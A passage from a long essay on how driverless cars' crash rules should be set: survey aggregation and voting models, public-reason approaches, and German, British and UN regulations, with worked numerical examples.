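If each person in a large population were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three options, the chance of a cycle would be about 9%. Real opinions aren't random, though, and a cycle can't arise if the options lie along a single scale and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. Motorway speeds are probably like that. Someone whose ideal is 70 mph will usually prefer 75 to 80. If residents vote this way, the median resident's favourite speed beats every other speed. Crash rules don't lie along any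 obvious scale, so a cycle is a more realistic worry for them.

### When the average contradicts the majority

The Moral Machine's main results are averages over choices, and an average can favour the young even if most people favour the old. Imagine a similar survey in which every dilemma is a choice between saving a young pedestrian and saving an old one. Only the young person is crossing legally in a third of the dilemmas, only the old person is in another third, and there is no legal difference between them in the rest.

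| | Only the young person crosses legally | Only the old person crosses legally | No legal difference | Effect of youth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of people | Spare the young | Spare the young | Spare the young | +1 |
| 60% of people | Spare the young | Spare the old | Spare the old | −1/3 |

The larger group chooses based on the signal and, when that doesn't settle the choice, spares the old. Its members spare the young a third of the time and the old two-thirds, a difference of −1/3. The average effect across both groups is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1/3) = +0.2. A researcher would correctly report that people spared the young in 60% of choices, even though 60% of the people would spare the old if all else were equal.

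*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that this can happen in any study of this type, even if every participant is rational. *Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020) reproduces its example of five voters choosing between male and female candidates from two parties. Three voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party, but they care more about party than sex. The other two prefer women and care more about sex than party. Across all six possible contests, the men get 14 votes and the women 16, so the average effect of being male is slightly negative (−1/15) even though most voters prefer men.

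The average comes out this way because it reflects both how many people hold a preference and how often that preference decides a choice. Imai notes that the method's critics and defenders agree about what the average measures and disagree only about whether it is the useful quantity. A campaign manager who wants to know how a candidate's sex affects her share of the vote needs the average, but it can be the wrong measure for the relativistic car, which is supposed to follow the majority.

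The average also depends on which dilemmas the researchers show. If none of the dilemmas in the invented survey involved a legal difference, the larger group would always spare the old, and the average effect would change sign, to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, even though nobody had changed their mind.

This problem is more serious for the Moral Machine's weak effects than for its strong ones. Suppose the players who disagree with the average behave like the 60% in the example, and everyone else always chooses by the attribute. Then up to 66% of players could prefer to spare men, all else being equal, and the average effect would still be 0.12 in favour of women. For the effect of 0.49 in favour of the young, at most 38% could prefer to spare the old. That share could be somewhat higher if age affected those players' choices even less often, but most players probably do prefer to spare the young. Abramson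 and colleagues offer a method for bounding such shares.

### A model of every voter

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that turns the Moral Machine's data into decisions. They intended it only for crashes in which every technical way out has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do. It works in four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 players, or about 14 each.
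2. Software fits a model to each player. It describes an outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls or elderly men, and gives each feature a weight. The weighted features add up to a score. If two outcomes score the same, the model predicts that the player is equally likely to choose either. If one scores a point higher, the player has an 84% chance of choosing it.
3. The software averages the 1.3 million sets of weights into one set, because a car can't consult over a million models in the instant before a crash.
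4. In a crash, the car uses the average weights to score each available outcome and picks the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the fourth step gives the same result as an election held within the averaged model. Different voting rules often pick different winners. Under plurality, the option with the most first choices wins. Under the Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it. In the averaged model, however, the highest-scoring outcome wins (or ties for first place) under both, and under any other rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support.

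The averaged model also makes the car more consistent. Suppose half of the voters rank five outcomes x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Under the Borda count, x wins with 6 points to y's 5. If u and v become impossible, y beats x by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about x or y. A car's options change from moment to moment, so its choice between x and y shouldn't depend on whether u and v are possible. Using a single set of scores avoids this reversal.

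However, this consistency comes from the strong assumption that everyone has the same weights and differs only by random noise, so the averaged model can't represent a cycle. Suppose each of the three groups above gives its favourite rule 2 points, its second choice 1 and its last choice 0. Every rule averages 1 point, so the rules tie. If Group 1 feels slightly more strongly and gives the age rule 2.5 points, the age rule wins, even though two-thirds of the country still prefers staying in lane to it.

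Averaging the weights can also override a simple majority. In the invented survey, suppose the 40% give weights of 6 to youth and 0 to legality, while the 60% give weights of −2 to youth and 4 to legality. The average weight of youth is 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = +1.2. When there is no legal difference, the car spares the young person, against the wishes of 60% of the population.

### What the accuracy figures measure

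Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often such conflicts occur. They generated 3,000 test cases, estimated which outcome would win a Borda count among the individual voter models, and compared it with the averaged model's choice. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two possible outcomes and 95.1% with ten. This is good evidence that averaging loses little, at least in cases like these. The mismatches may well be concentrated in cases where people are almost evenly split, which is also where a society would most need a reliable count.

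These figures don't measure how well the models represent the people. Fourteen answers can't pin down 23 weights, because many different sets of weights fit the same answers. The researchers could check the fitted models only on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. With 20 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the models picked the right winner among five options 74.6% of the time, rising to 88.2% with 100 comparisons. The real players gave fewer answers than the simulated voters, and their models had more features.

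Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage and point to two remedies. One is to assume that players' weights come from a common distribution, so that each player's model can use information from the others. Later work on the same data did this and predicted individual choices better. The other remedy is to ask fewer people more questions. A project with a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food built models of a few dozen people involved in the charity's work, many of whom answered up to 100 comparisons. The models predicted about 90% of their choices. For a car, this would mean replacing the crowd of players with a much smaller panel, which the government would have to choose carefully.

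### Credible decisions and ethical ones

Noothigattu and colleagues say that their system can arguably make "credible" decisions. Kim and colleagues point out that credible decisions aren't necessarily ethical. They doubt that any way of adding up preferences can make a decision ethical, because preferences are only facts about people. Economists call scores that represent preferences "utility", which makes this problem easy to miss. For a utilitarian, utility is something good in itself, such as happiness, but in the voting system it only measures what someone chose, possibly out of prejudice.

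Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar point about a system for allocating donor kidneys. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, that doesn't make the young patient nine times as valuable.

One defence, which they quote from earlier work by Conitzer and colleagues, is that combining many people's views can cancel out individual moral mistakes. This works when the mistakes differ from person to person. If half of the players give executives a point too much and the other half a point too little, the average is right. If everyone gives them a point too much, the average is also a point too high, however many people play. A relativist would deny that everyone could be mistaken in this way, so averaging can't settle the dispute between relativists and their critics.

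Noothigattu and colleagues themselves question whether sex and profession should affect who lives, and they regard adding ethical and legal principles as the most important next step. The principles wouldn't have to cover every case, because the car could use the vote for the rest. This is a better design than voting on everything, though the principles would then take precedence over the voters' judgments.

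*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the method to other definitions of when one option is better than another, such as when a majority prefers it. The same option wins under each definition, and the paper takes this agreement to justify choosing that option. But the agreement shows only that the result doesn't depend on the choice of definition. It also requires opinions to follow a suitably regular pattern, and those of the three groups in the cycle don't.

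The paper also warns that people may lie about their preferences or vote several times. Averaging gives them a reason to exaggerate. A player who mildly prefers the young can choose them every time, and the software will overestimate the weight she puts on youth.

### Minorities within a territory

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) takes its title from the worry that a minority could lose every time. If one group has 70% of the population and another has 30%, the smaller group loses every dispute settled by a straight vote. Averaging lets the minority win sometimes, because it counts strength of feeling. The minority wins if its members care more than 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3, times as much as the majority, but never wins if both groups care equally.

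Smaller territories help a minority only if its members live close together. A religious community that makes up most of one valley would decide the rule there if the valley counted as a society. Blind pedestrians are a minority everywhere, so no border would give them a majority. They could be outvoted even on a question that affects them far more than their neighbours, such as whether a nearly silent car should wait at a crossing that looks empty.

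The car could instead draw lots, picking one resident at random for each crash and following her rule. A view held by 30% of residents would then win about 30% of disputes. Nobody would gain by exaggerating her views, because that wouldn't improve her chance of being picked. But two cars in the same crash could draw different rules. And if 5% of residents wanted cars to aim at foreigners, about 5% of draws would select that rule, so a lottery needs limits on what people can choose at least as much as a majority vote does.

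### How often to ask again

Pölzler thinks researchers would have to repeat their surveys at short intervals, because beliefs are particularly likely to change while driverless cars are new. When opinion is closely divided, frequent surveys will also show shifts that are due only to chance in who was sampled. Suppose 51% of residents would spare the boy and 49% the adult, and nobody changes their mind. A perfectly random sample of 1,000 people has about a 26% chance of showing a majority for the adult. Two surveys in a row would show different majorities nearly 40% of the time, so a car that followed each new result would often switch between sparing the boy and sparing the adult.

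A larger sample of 10,000 people lowers the chance of a wrong result to about 2%. But if 1,000 small regions each counted as a separate culture, every round of surveys would need 10 million people.

A government could instead keep the existing rule until, say, 55% of respondents opposed it in two surveys in a row. Pedestrians and other drivers would have time to learn how the cars behave, and the software wouldn't change because of a brief scandal. But the cars would sometimes follow a rule that most people no longer believed was right. On Pölzler's definition, the old rule becomes wrong as soon as the majority changes, so a relativist would have to accept that the cars would, for a while, follow a rule known to be wrong. If support for the new rule settled at 53%, this would continue indefinitely.

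## Deciding by public justification instead of by polling

Even a careful poll will leave some residents in the minority. A woman who wants cars to spare the boy can ask why she has to live with the opposite rule, and "because 53% wanted it" may not satisfy her. Some philosophers think she is owed a justification she could accept even though she would have chosen differently. They treat the choice of rule as a political question about how people who disagree can share the roads.

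### What should we do?

Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, starts with left turns across oncoming traffic. Each turn carries a tiny risk, but a large fleet makes so many that the expected injuries add up. The cars could drive round the block instead, which is safer but slower. Choosing between the routes means deciding how much delay is worth accepting to prevent an injury.

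Himmelreich thinks that neither a moral theory nor social science can settle which moral standards should govern autonomous vehicles. It is an open question whether any one theory is correct, and even a correct theory would not justify rushing to impose its answer on everyone. Data about people can reflect prejudice. For example, research he cites suggests that a pedestrian's race may affect whether drivers yield at a crosswalk. A survey can measure a disagreement, but people also disagree about how to resolve it.

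Himmelreich wants designers to adopt three concerns from political philosophy. Reasonable pluralism recognises that people often disagree for good reasons, because the issues are complex and they have learned different values from experience. Respect for human agency means leaving people free, within limits, to decide for themselves, even if they make mistakes. Legitimate authority concerns who makes a rule and how. Himmelreich thinks companies should democratise decisions that affect people's safety or liberty, for example through government regulation or public deliberation.

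These concerns can conflict. Letting each passenger decide whether the car turns left respects the passenger's agency, but oncoming drivers share the risk without having authorised it.

In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez separate politics from morality more sharply. They think a person deliberates morally when she asks what she should do about other people's interests, treated as ends in themselves, and politically when she asks what "we" should do, given our ends and the means we have. A driver whose brakes fail may face the moral question, while a legislator writing rules for every car faces the political one, even if she works alone.

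To her, residents' moral beliefs are social facts that she has to consider along with other facts but need not obey. A parliament might conclude that its community wants traffic policy to save as many lives as possible, and that protecting pedestrians, the weaker side, usually achieves this. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues don't think a law protecting pedestrians would favour one part of society over another, since the same people both walk and drive.

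Each community ranks its own ends, so different countries can properly choose different rules. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues deny that this is a harmful form of relativism, because whether a rule serves a community's ends has an objective answer. But this reply covers only the choice of means. Suppose a community ranked the convenience of its rich above the lives of its poor. By their test, a car that served this ranking well would be politically good. They allow anyone to criticise it morally, but think the political perspective should usually take precedence when legislators regulate AVs. They regard identifying a community's ends as mainly an empirical matter and don't address how to do it.

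### Which reasons may support a rule

Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, try to keep moral limits on political decisions without choosing one moral theory for everyone. They follow John Rawls, who argued that people in a free society will always hold several reasonable but incompatible religions, philosophies and worldviews. A rule that affects basic rights, such as the right to life, cannot rest on just one of these. It needs support from the political commitments that all reasonable citizens share, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus.

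People may share a commitment for different reasons. A Christian and a utilitarian could both accept that nobody may treat a person as a mere object, the Christian because God made that person and the utilitarian because people are happier in a society with this principle.

Brändle and Schmidt describe a procedure, known as full reflective equilibrium, for getting from shared commitments to a rule:

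1. Find out which relevant commitments citizens really share. Surveys, philosophical argument and existing law all provide evidence.
2. Put these commitments together and look for conflicts. For example, a right to mobility may conflict with the belief that nobody may impose a serious health risk on someone else.
3. Resolve the conflicts by revising commitments, none of which is immune. Different revisions produce rival systems.
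4. Choose the most plausible system. A rule for cars is justified if it belongs to that system, though new experience can reopen the question.

Under public justification, a moral belief gains no special authority from being held by the car's owner or from being common locally. Brändle and Schmidt treat the Moral Machine's results as limited evidence for the first step, and warn against mistaking a majority in those results for sufficient political legitimation.

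The table applies their test to two rules. The verdicts are illustrative, and assume a society that generally forbids age discrimination.

| Rule | Reason offered | Could it justify the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Spare the young | Most residents would spare them | No, this reports their opinion without giving a reason for it |
| Spare the young | A sacred text puts children first | Not by itself, because only believers accept the text |
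| Spare the young | The young have more happiness ahead of them | Not by itself, if it relies on a utilitarian view that others reject |
| Spare the young | Everyone is young once, so everyone gets a turn at being favoured | Perhaps, but it conflicts with the commitment against age discrimination |
| Reduce total injuries | Everyone has a right to bodily integrity | It provides a shared starting point, but doesn't settle who should bear the remaining risk |

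"Spare the young" would probably fail in such a society, though not because most people oppose it. Requiring cars to slow down near children could address some of the same concern. Everyone can accept the reason for this rule, which is that children are worse than adults at judging traffic, and it doesn't make an adult's life count for less.

The rule "reduce total injuries" does better at first. But Brändle and Schmidt give two reasons why a car might move away from a cyclist and accept a higher risk of hitting an object. The cyclist would probably suffer worse injuries, and it may also be unfair to put most of the risk on her when the car's speed and mass create it. These reasons usually, but not always, support the same choice.

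Suppose that moving away cuts the cyclist's risk of serious injury from 4 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, but exposes each passenger to a new risk of 1 in 10,000. With two passengers, the total risk falls from 4 to 3 in 10,000, so the car should move. With four, it rises to 5 in 10,000, so the car should stay close to the cyclist. A cyclist would therefore get less room from a full car than from a half-empty one. Citizens who accepted the rule in general might reject this result and limit the risk that passengers can shift to people outside, which would mean that the rule no longer always minimised injuries.

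Brändle and Schmidt argue against letting political parties bargain over the rule, because a bargain lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. They argue that a rule based on shared convictions is more stable, which also helps the engineers who have to follow it. Such a rule also respects citizens' political autonomy, they add, because citizens could reach it by reflecting on their own beliefs.

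Andersson, in *Autonomy, Community, and the Justification of Public Reason*, challenges a similar appeal to autonomy, arguing that in realistic circumstances political autonomy will often count against public reason. If most citizens would rather argue about the boy's life from their religion, asking them to use only shared reasons may not feel much like self-government.

### Testing preferences against theories

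*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) gives surveys a larger role. Under CREP, researchers collect the public's preferences and screen out unreliable ones. Policymakers, advised by experts and perhaps citizens' juries, then compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories.

Researchers screen out answers that change with irrelevant details of wording or question order. They also have to check that respondents are representative, understand the issue and have time to think. If what people say clearly conflicts with what they do, researchers give more weight to what they do.

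That last instruction is risky. Many American drivers read texts while driving although they call it very dangerous, and for them the instruction would replace a belief with a habit they condemn.

Savulescu and colleagues apply the second stage to three of the preferences recorded in the Moral Machine experiment. The contractualists in the table ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the crash.

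| Preference | Utilitarians | Contractualists | Kantians, on a strict reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | Agree | Probably agree when the age gap is large | Disagree | Needs more research and deliberation |
| Save women | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | Rejected, however popular |

They suggest that a car might save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. They base this partly on a survey about intensive care for infants. Respondents favoured the infant expected to live much longer, but tended to prefer a coin toss when life expectancies were close, such as 40 and 41 years.

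Under this method, policymakers should therefore ignore a public preference if all or most reasonable theories oppose it, but give public opinion more weight if the theories disagree with one another. That is a bigger role for the public than the short first version of the proposal seemed to allow. That version, *From public preferences to ethical policy* (Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell, 2019), said that preferences should inform AV design only to the degree that they match major ethical theories.

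But Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject. They suggest giving more weight to the theories that better reflect public views. This could bring a prejudice back in if a theory supports it, although screening might remove it first.

Counting theories has the same problem as counting people, because the result depends on which ones are included. Utilitarians and contractualists outvote Kantians on saving the larger group, but adding strict egalitarians, who would toss a coin, would produce a tie. The method needs a justified criterion for including theories, and "serious candidates within moral philosophy" is vague.

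The screening of the Moral Machine data also seems too lenient. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that the preferences are probably robust, partly because the responses varied little with players' personal characteristics. But in Bigman and Gray's experiments, most participants no longer chose to save children over the elderly once they could ask the car to treat both equally. A preference that depends so much on the available answers needed more testing before anyone compared it with a theory.

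### Paulo and Kirchmair's tie-breaker

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, use this method and turn to human rights in cases it leaves unclear. Hölzer (2025) explains their argument in *Enter Technico*, a review of the book. Principles of justice are meant to guide action, so they have to make sense to the people who use them. Philosophers should help the public formulate principles and see their implications, without dictating answers or approving whatever the majority wants. On this view, the case for a policy is stronger the more people support it and the better it fits moral theories.

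Paulo and Kirchmair count age among the unclear cases. Moral Machine players favoured the young, but 61.1% of participants in one of Bigman and Gray's studies preferred equal treatment. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree too. Paulo and Kirchmair therefore turn to the human right to equality, which in most jurisdictions includes a ban on age discrimination, and conclude that cars should ignore age.

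Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but says his views are his own, sympathises with the project. He objects that the book hardly explains how to balance public support against moral theory, including how much popularity would make up for a poor fit with the theories. He adds that human rights may duplicate what some theories already include, and may not help in choosing between two rules that both respect them.

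The second point doesn't seem very damaging to the tie-breaker. Human rights can settle a dispute between utilitarians and Kantians without being a new source of moral truth, if both sides have reasons to accept them. The problem of balancing is more serious, because two committees could follow the method correctly and recommend different rules.

Hölzer also disputes a figure behind the book's most important empirical finding. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of participants in the same study preferred to save more people even when they could choose equality, while 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer, citing the study's supplementary material, thinks they may have swapped the two numbers. If he is right, most participants wanted cars to ignore how many people were in each group, and the finding would lose much of its support.

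Hölzer cites a specific page, so anyone who relies on the 81.6% should check it against the original data. In the intensive-care survey that Savulescu and colleagues cite, only 2 of 109 people chose to toss a coin between saving one life and saving five, which gives some reason to doubt Hölzer's reading. But those respondents were answering a different question about different victims, so the survey can't settle whether he is right.

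Hölzer's technical criticism is convincing. Current cars can't reliably identify a person's age, sex or social status, and can't always count the people in a group. Surveys meant to guide policy should therefore describe choices that cars can make. A car can also treat people unequally even if no rule requires it. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller, so removing age from the crash rule won't make the risks equal. Policymakers have to decide how much of this inequality to accept.

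Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default instead of swerving, at least until they can predict the results of swerving well enough. He thinks this fits the book's recommendations to reduce risk, respect traffic rules and limit active interference. Braking can conflict with another recommendation, to save the greatest number, if the larger group is straight ahead. He answers that Paulo and Kirchmair treat risk reduction as the overarching principle, and that swerving introduces risks the car can't control. That is a good reason for caution when the car is unsure, but it doesn't support braking in the rare case where swerving is clearly safer overall.

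### Who counts as reasonable?

Public reason depends on some moral standards of its own, even though it is supposed to avoid imposing one morality on everyone. The rule only has to be acceptable to "reasonable" citizens, who for Rawls are willing to treat one another as free and equal. A majority that wanted cars to favour white people could not justify this to the people it put at risk. Public reason therefore rules out such cars even if 90% of residents want them, whereas simple relativism would require them.

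Brändle and Schmidt acknowledge that the shared commitments are moral, but reply that citizens of a particular society actually hold them, so nobody has to prove that they are true for everyone. One democracy might share the belief that killing is worse than letting die while another might not, so their cars could differ. But a majority can't vote to stop justifying rules to a minority. A universalist will probably welcome that limit, and a relativist could accept it as part of the morality of liberal societies.

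Brändle and Schmidt restrict their proposal to liberal democracies, because the political regime influences what citizens believe and whether they can say it freely. People in an illiberal society can still use the method privately or in limited public settings, but it gives them much less guidance because they lack the open debate that would show which commitments they share.

A carmaker selling there still needs some rule. It could use the theoretical half of Savulescu and colleagues' method to reject preferences that no serious theory supports, though a survey alone would not make the remaining rules legitimate. Human rights might also justify refusing to build a car that favours people with high social-credit scores. Most countries have ratified the main human rights treaties, but Hölzer warns that ratification doesn't guarantee a government will interpret or apply them properly. Neither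 method determines exactly which rules should replace the ones the carmaker rejects.

### From shared reasons to software

Even in a liberal democracy, shared reasons may be too vague for a programmer to use. Brändle and Schmidt distinguish a substantial consensus, with many shared principles and beliefs, from an insubstantial one. They suggest that a substantial consensus might, for example, produce the rule that a car in a crash dilemma should keep its course unless it can significantly reduce the risk to whoever is worst off.

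This is fairly precise, but "significantly" still needs a number, and citizens who share the principle could disagree about that number. In the earlier example of Leben's rule, swerving cut the worst-off person's risk of dying from 0.9 to 0.6 but doubled the expected number of deaths. The car may swerve if that reduction counts as significant, and otherwise it stays on course.

When the consensus is insubstantial, Brändle and Schmidt consider giving cars roughly the same rules as human drivers. They call this a stopgap. Traffic law uses terms such as "anticipatory driving" that people understand through experience but programmers find hard to specify. Using roughly the same rules also misses the chance to give cars better rules than humans could follow.

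A society might even have reason to ban AVs. Its members might not agree on how good a human driver an AV has to match, or they might share values that engineers can't be sure machine-learning software will follow. Brändle and Schmidt doubt that societies would stop the technology for these reasons.

Public reason doesn't produce a single number, but that isn't a fair reason to reject it. A poll can measure precisely how much weight people give to youth, but that figure is no use if age shouldn't count at all. A legislature could first use shared reasons to exclude some rules, then vote on the rest. Those who lost the vote would still dislike the result, but others could justify the chosen rule to them.

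### What passengers and cities could still choose

Himmelreich would let passengers set at least some driving parameters. Savulescu and colleagues oppose letting people program their own cars for crashes, because they expect people to favour themselves and their families, which would leave everyone worse off. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues also resist leaving such settings to buyers, and would treat all the AVs in a territory as one fleet under common rules. They admit that a society valuing individual freedom above almost everything could decide otherwise.

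These views are compatible if the choices concern different risks. A legislature could require cars to avoid the most dangerous left turns and let passengers choose to avoid the others if they don't mind a longer trip. A passenger in a hurry could not lower the requirement, because oncoming drivers would bear some of the risk. This would give each passenger some freedom, for a reason that people outside the car could accept.

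Local custom can count for a similar reason. Everyone has an interest in cars not endangering people who rely on a custom, such as Pittsburgh's early left turn, so public reason can support accommodating it.

Local moral belief has the most influence when several rules are acceptable. Suppose two cities both want cars to avoid dangerous left turns, but one will accept an average delay of two minutes per trip and the other only one. If both limits are safe enough to justify to the people at risk, each city can choose its own by a vote or a survey. A car crossing from one city to the other would then change how it chose routes, much as a car programmed to follow moral relativism would change its settings.

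## Which standard existing laws and official guidelines use

German law starts from the fixed principle that nobody's life counts for less because of who they are. The UN and Britain base their standards on how people drive, but exclude bad drivers. American regulators have mostly held cars to the written traffic rules, even where people often break them. None of the German, British, UN or EU documents requires a carmaker to follow a poll of residents or the opinion of the car's owner.

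### Germany's ban on counting age

The German ethics commission that Udo Di Fabio headed had 14 members, including lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The transport ministry, then called BMVI, published the commission's 20 rules in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The members consulted outside experts and took test drives, but the procedure they describe doesn't include a survey of the public.

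In crash dilemmas, Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims (sacrificing some people to save others) and forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people. But general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" under the rule.

These parts are hard to reconcile, because a car programmed to reduce injuries will sometimes hit one person to spare three. The commission compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand, when nobody knows who those few will be. Programming that lowers every road user's risk equally would likewise be in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of anyone it later kills. Yet the commission refused to conclude that a car may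 sacrifice one person to save several. Its members couldn't agree about cases in which everyone is already in danger, and they recommended further study.

The condition that everyone's risk falls equally is also stricter than it looks. Suppose a car has to hit either three people walking together or one person walking alone. A coin toss would give each side an even chance of being hit. If the car always spares the larger group, people who usually walk with others are safer, but someone who always walks alone will be hit in every such crash. The programming was never in her interest, so the comparison with vaccination fails for her.

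In 2021, the German parliament turned part of this into law. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to move driverless cars from trials into regular operation. Section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act requires such a car to have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

- It avoids and reduces harm.
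- If the car can't avoid harming one thing or another, such as a person or a parked car, it gives human life the highest priority.
- If the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

The Act neither bans offsetting nor requires a car to save the larger group, so section 1e leaves the manufacturer to decide how to treat the number of people at risk. In the case of the boy and the adult, the car may not favour the boy for being young. The Act is less clear about the pedestrian signal. Crossing on red is something the boy did, not a characteristic like his age, but section 1e has no rule that it should count against him.

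The transport ministry's ordinance on approving and operating these cars, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), last amended in May 2026, adds some detail. One requirement is that a car must not rank the protection of other people below that of its occupants, which rules out every position above 0.5 on the ethical knob. This requirement became known as the "Mercedes rule" after a Mercedes representative suggested that the company's cars would put their occupants first.

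The commission's standard is a fixed principle derived from human dignity. The commission relied on a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court overturned a law allowing the state to shoot down hijacked planes, because this would treat the innocent passengers as mere instruments for saving others.

### When a law overrules popular belief

Germany's ban on considering age conflicts with the choices of Moral Machine players, who spared the younger group about three-quarters of the time. Even if most Germans share that preference, cars in Germany must not be programmed to follow it.

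The law could still express what Germans believe. Someone may choose to save the child in a survey and also think that the state should never rank citizens by age. Once she notices the conflict, she may decide that the general belief matters more. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment over saving children when they had the option, so people other than judges hold this view too.

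A society may also want to settle such questions before a particular case stirs up strong feelings. Germany's constitution, adopted in 1949 after a dictatorship that had sorted people by their supposed worth, protects human dignity in its first article. Parliament can't abolish that principle, even with the two-thirds majority that other constitutional changes need. A German who supports this arrangement believes, on reflection, that some of her own future preferences shouldn't become law. Kriebitz and colleagues (2022) describe Germany's ethics code, along with UN and American state rules, as attempts to answer societal concerns with collective standards.

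But a law doesn't prove what people believe on reflection. Parliaments can pass laws that don't match voters' views, and the commission's 14 experts don't represent the country. A fairer test would be to give a representative group of Germans the commission's reasons and a case in which following the rule leads to a child's death, let them discuss it for a day, and ask whether they would keep the rule. If most of them wanted to repeal it, the rule might still be right, but it would no longer reflect their shared belief.

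The commission also took individual judgement seriously. In its example, a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing and can avoid them only by going over the cliff. A human driver decides for himself whether to risk his life. If a programmer has decided in advance, the person in the car no longer makes that choice, even if the programmer's decision is ethically correct. The BMVI report calls this a threat to human self-determination.

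Although that sounds like an argument for the individual-belief standard, the commission didn't propose a personal ethics setting. It wanted people to remain free to drive themselves, opposed making automated driving compulsory merely because it is safer, and denied that safety always comes before freedom. Under its rules, a person can choose whether to let the car drive but can't have it programmed to select victims by age.

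### Whose driving counts as careful

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a car may drive itself. The principles must aim for these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on a draft of the principles, quotes the same standard from the UN's new regulation on automated driving.

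The last of the draft's ten principles applies the practice standard, corrected by an ideal. Under it, when engineers use data from human drivers, those drivers should be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, and should represent drivers in Great Britain in comparable places. A car trained on all British motorway traffic would learn from the 44% of cars that exceed the limit, but this principle excludes them. The car can still learn a lot from the remaining drivers, such as how much room people leave when they merge. But their behaviour can't justify the filter, because someone had to decide beforehand that drunk, distracted and lawbreaking drivers make bad models.

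The draft also requires cars to obey traffic law and speed limits, so on the clear motorway an AV would drive at no more than 70 mph. Under another principle, cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. A fleet that protected its passengers well but hit more cyclists than human drivers do could breach that principle even if total injuries fell.

Public opinion had some influence on the standard. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some of them because they wanted a higher one. Participants in six government-commissioned workshops gave it moderate support, which grew once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard. They also found its wording somewhat ambiguous. One suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam as the benchmark. Similarly, for automated lane keeping, the Dutch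 vehicle authority treats a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

Ministers rejected a higher standard partly because nobody had defined one they could measure, and partly because it would go beyond the UN's rules and delay the cars. These are practical reasons, and someone who thought machines should be much safer than people could accept them and still find the standard too low.

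The Act's second aim is that British roads should be safer with AVs than without them. The government expects the first aim to achieve the second, but that depends on how much people travel. Suppose average drivers cause 100 injuries over a certain distance and careful drivers cause 70. If AVs replaced all human drivers and matched the careful ones, but cheap, easy travel increased the distance travelled by half, there would be 105 injuries, even though each mile would be safer.

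### Turning a careful driver into numbers

The draft has no numerical target, such as a required percentage cut in collisions. The government says that early British fleets will be too small to provide the evidence, and that crash figures become available only after a car is on the road. For example, about five people die per billion vehicle miles on British roads. A fleet with no fatal crashes would still have to drive about 600 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower, more than twice the driverless distance Waymo had reported by June 2026.

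Regulators can instead test how a car behaves in a specific situation. As Suryana and colleagues explain, the UN has models of how a competent and careful driver responds in situations such as another car cutting in or the car ahead braking. A test compares the AV with the model on measures such as following distance in seconds and time to collision.

UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for cars that keep their lane automatically, contains one of these models. The model driver notices a car cutting in once it has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Braking increases over the next 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

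Suppose the car cutting in is travelling 20 km/h slower than the model's human driver. She gets 6.4 metres closer to it before she starts to brake and another 3.6 metres closer before she matches its speed, about 10 metres in total. If the gap is 15 metres when she notices the car, she avoids a crash, so an automated car must avoid one too. If the gap is 8 metres, she hits the other car, and the model doesn't require an automated car to avoid the crash.

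The same regulation sets a minimum following distance that grows with speed. At 60 km/h it is 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres. In a city where most drivers stay one second behind the vehicle ahead, a car that copied them would follow at 17 metres and break the rule.

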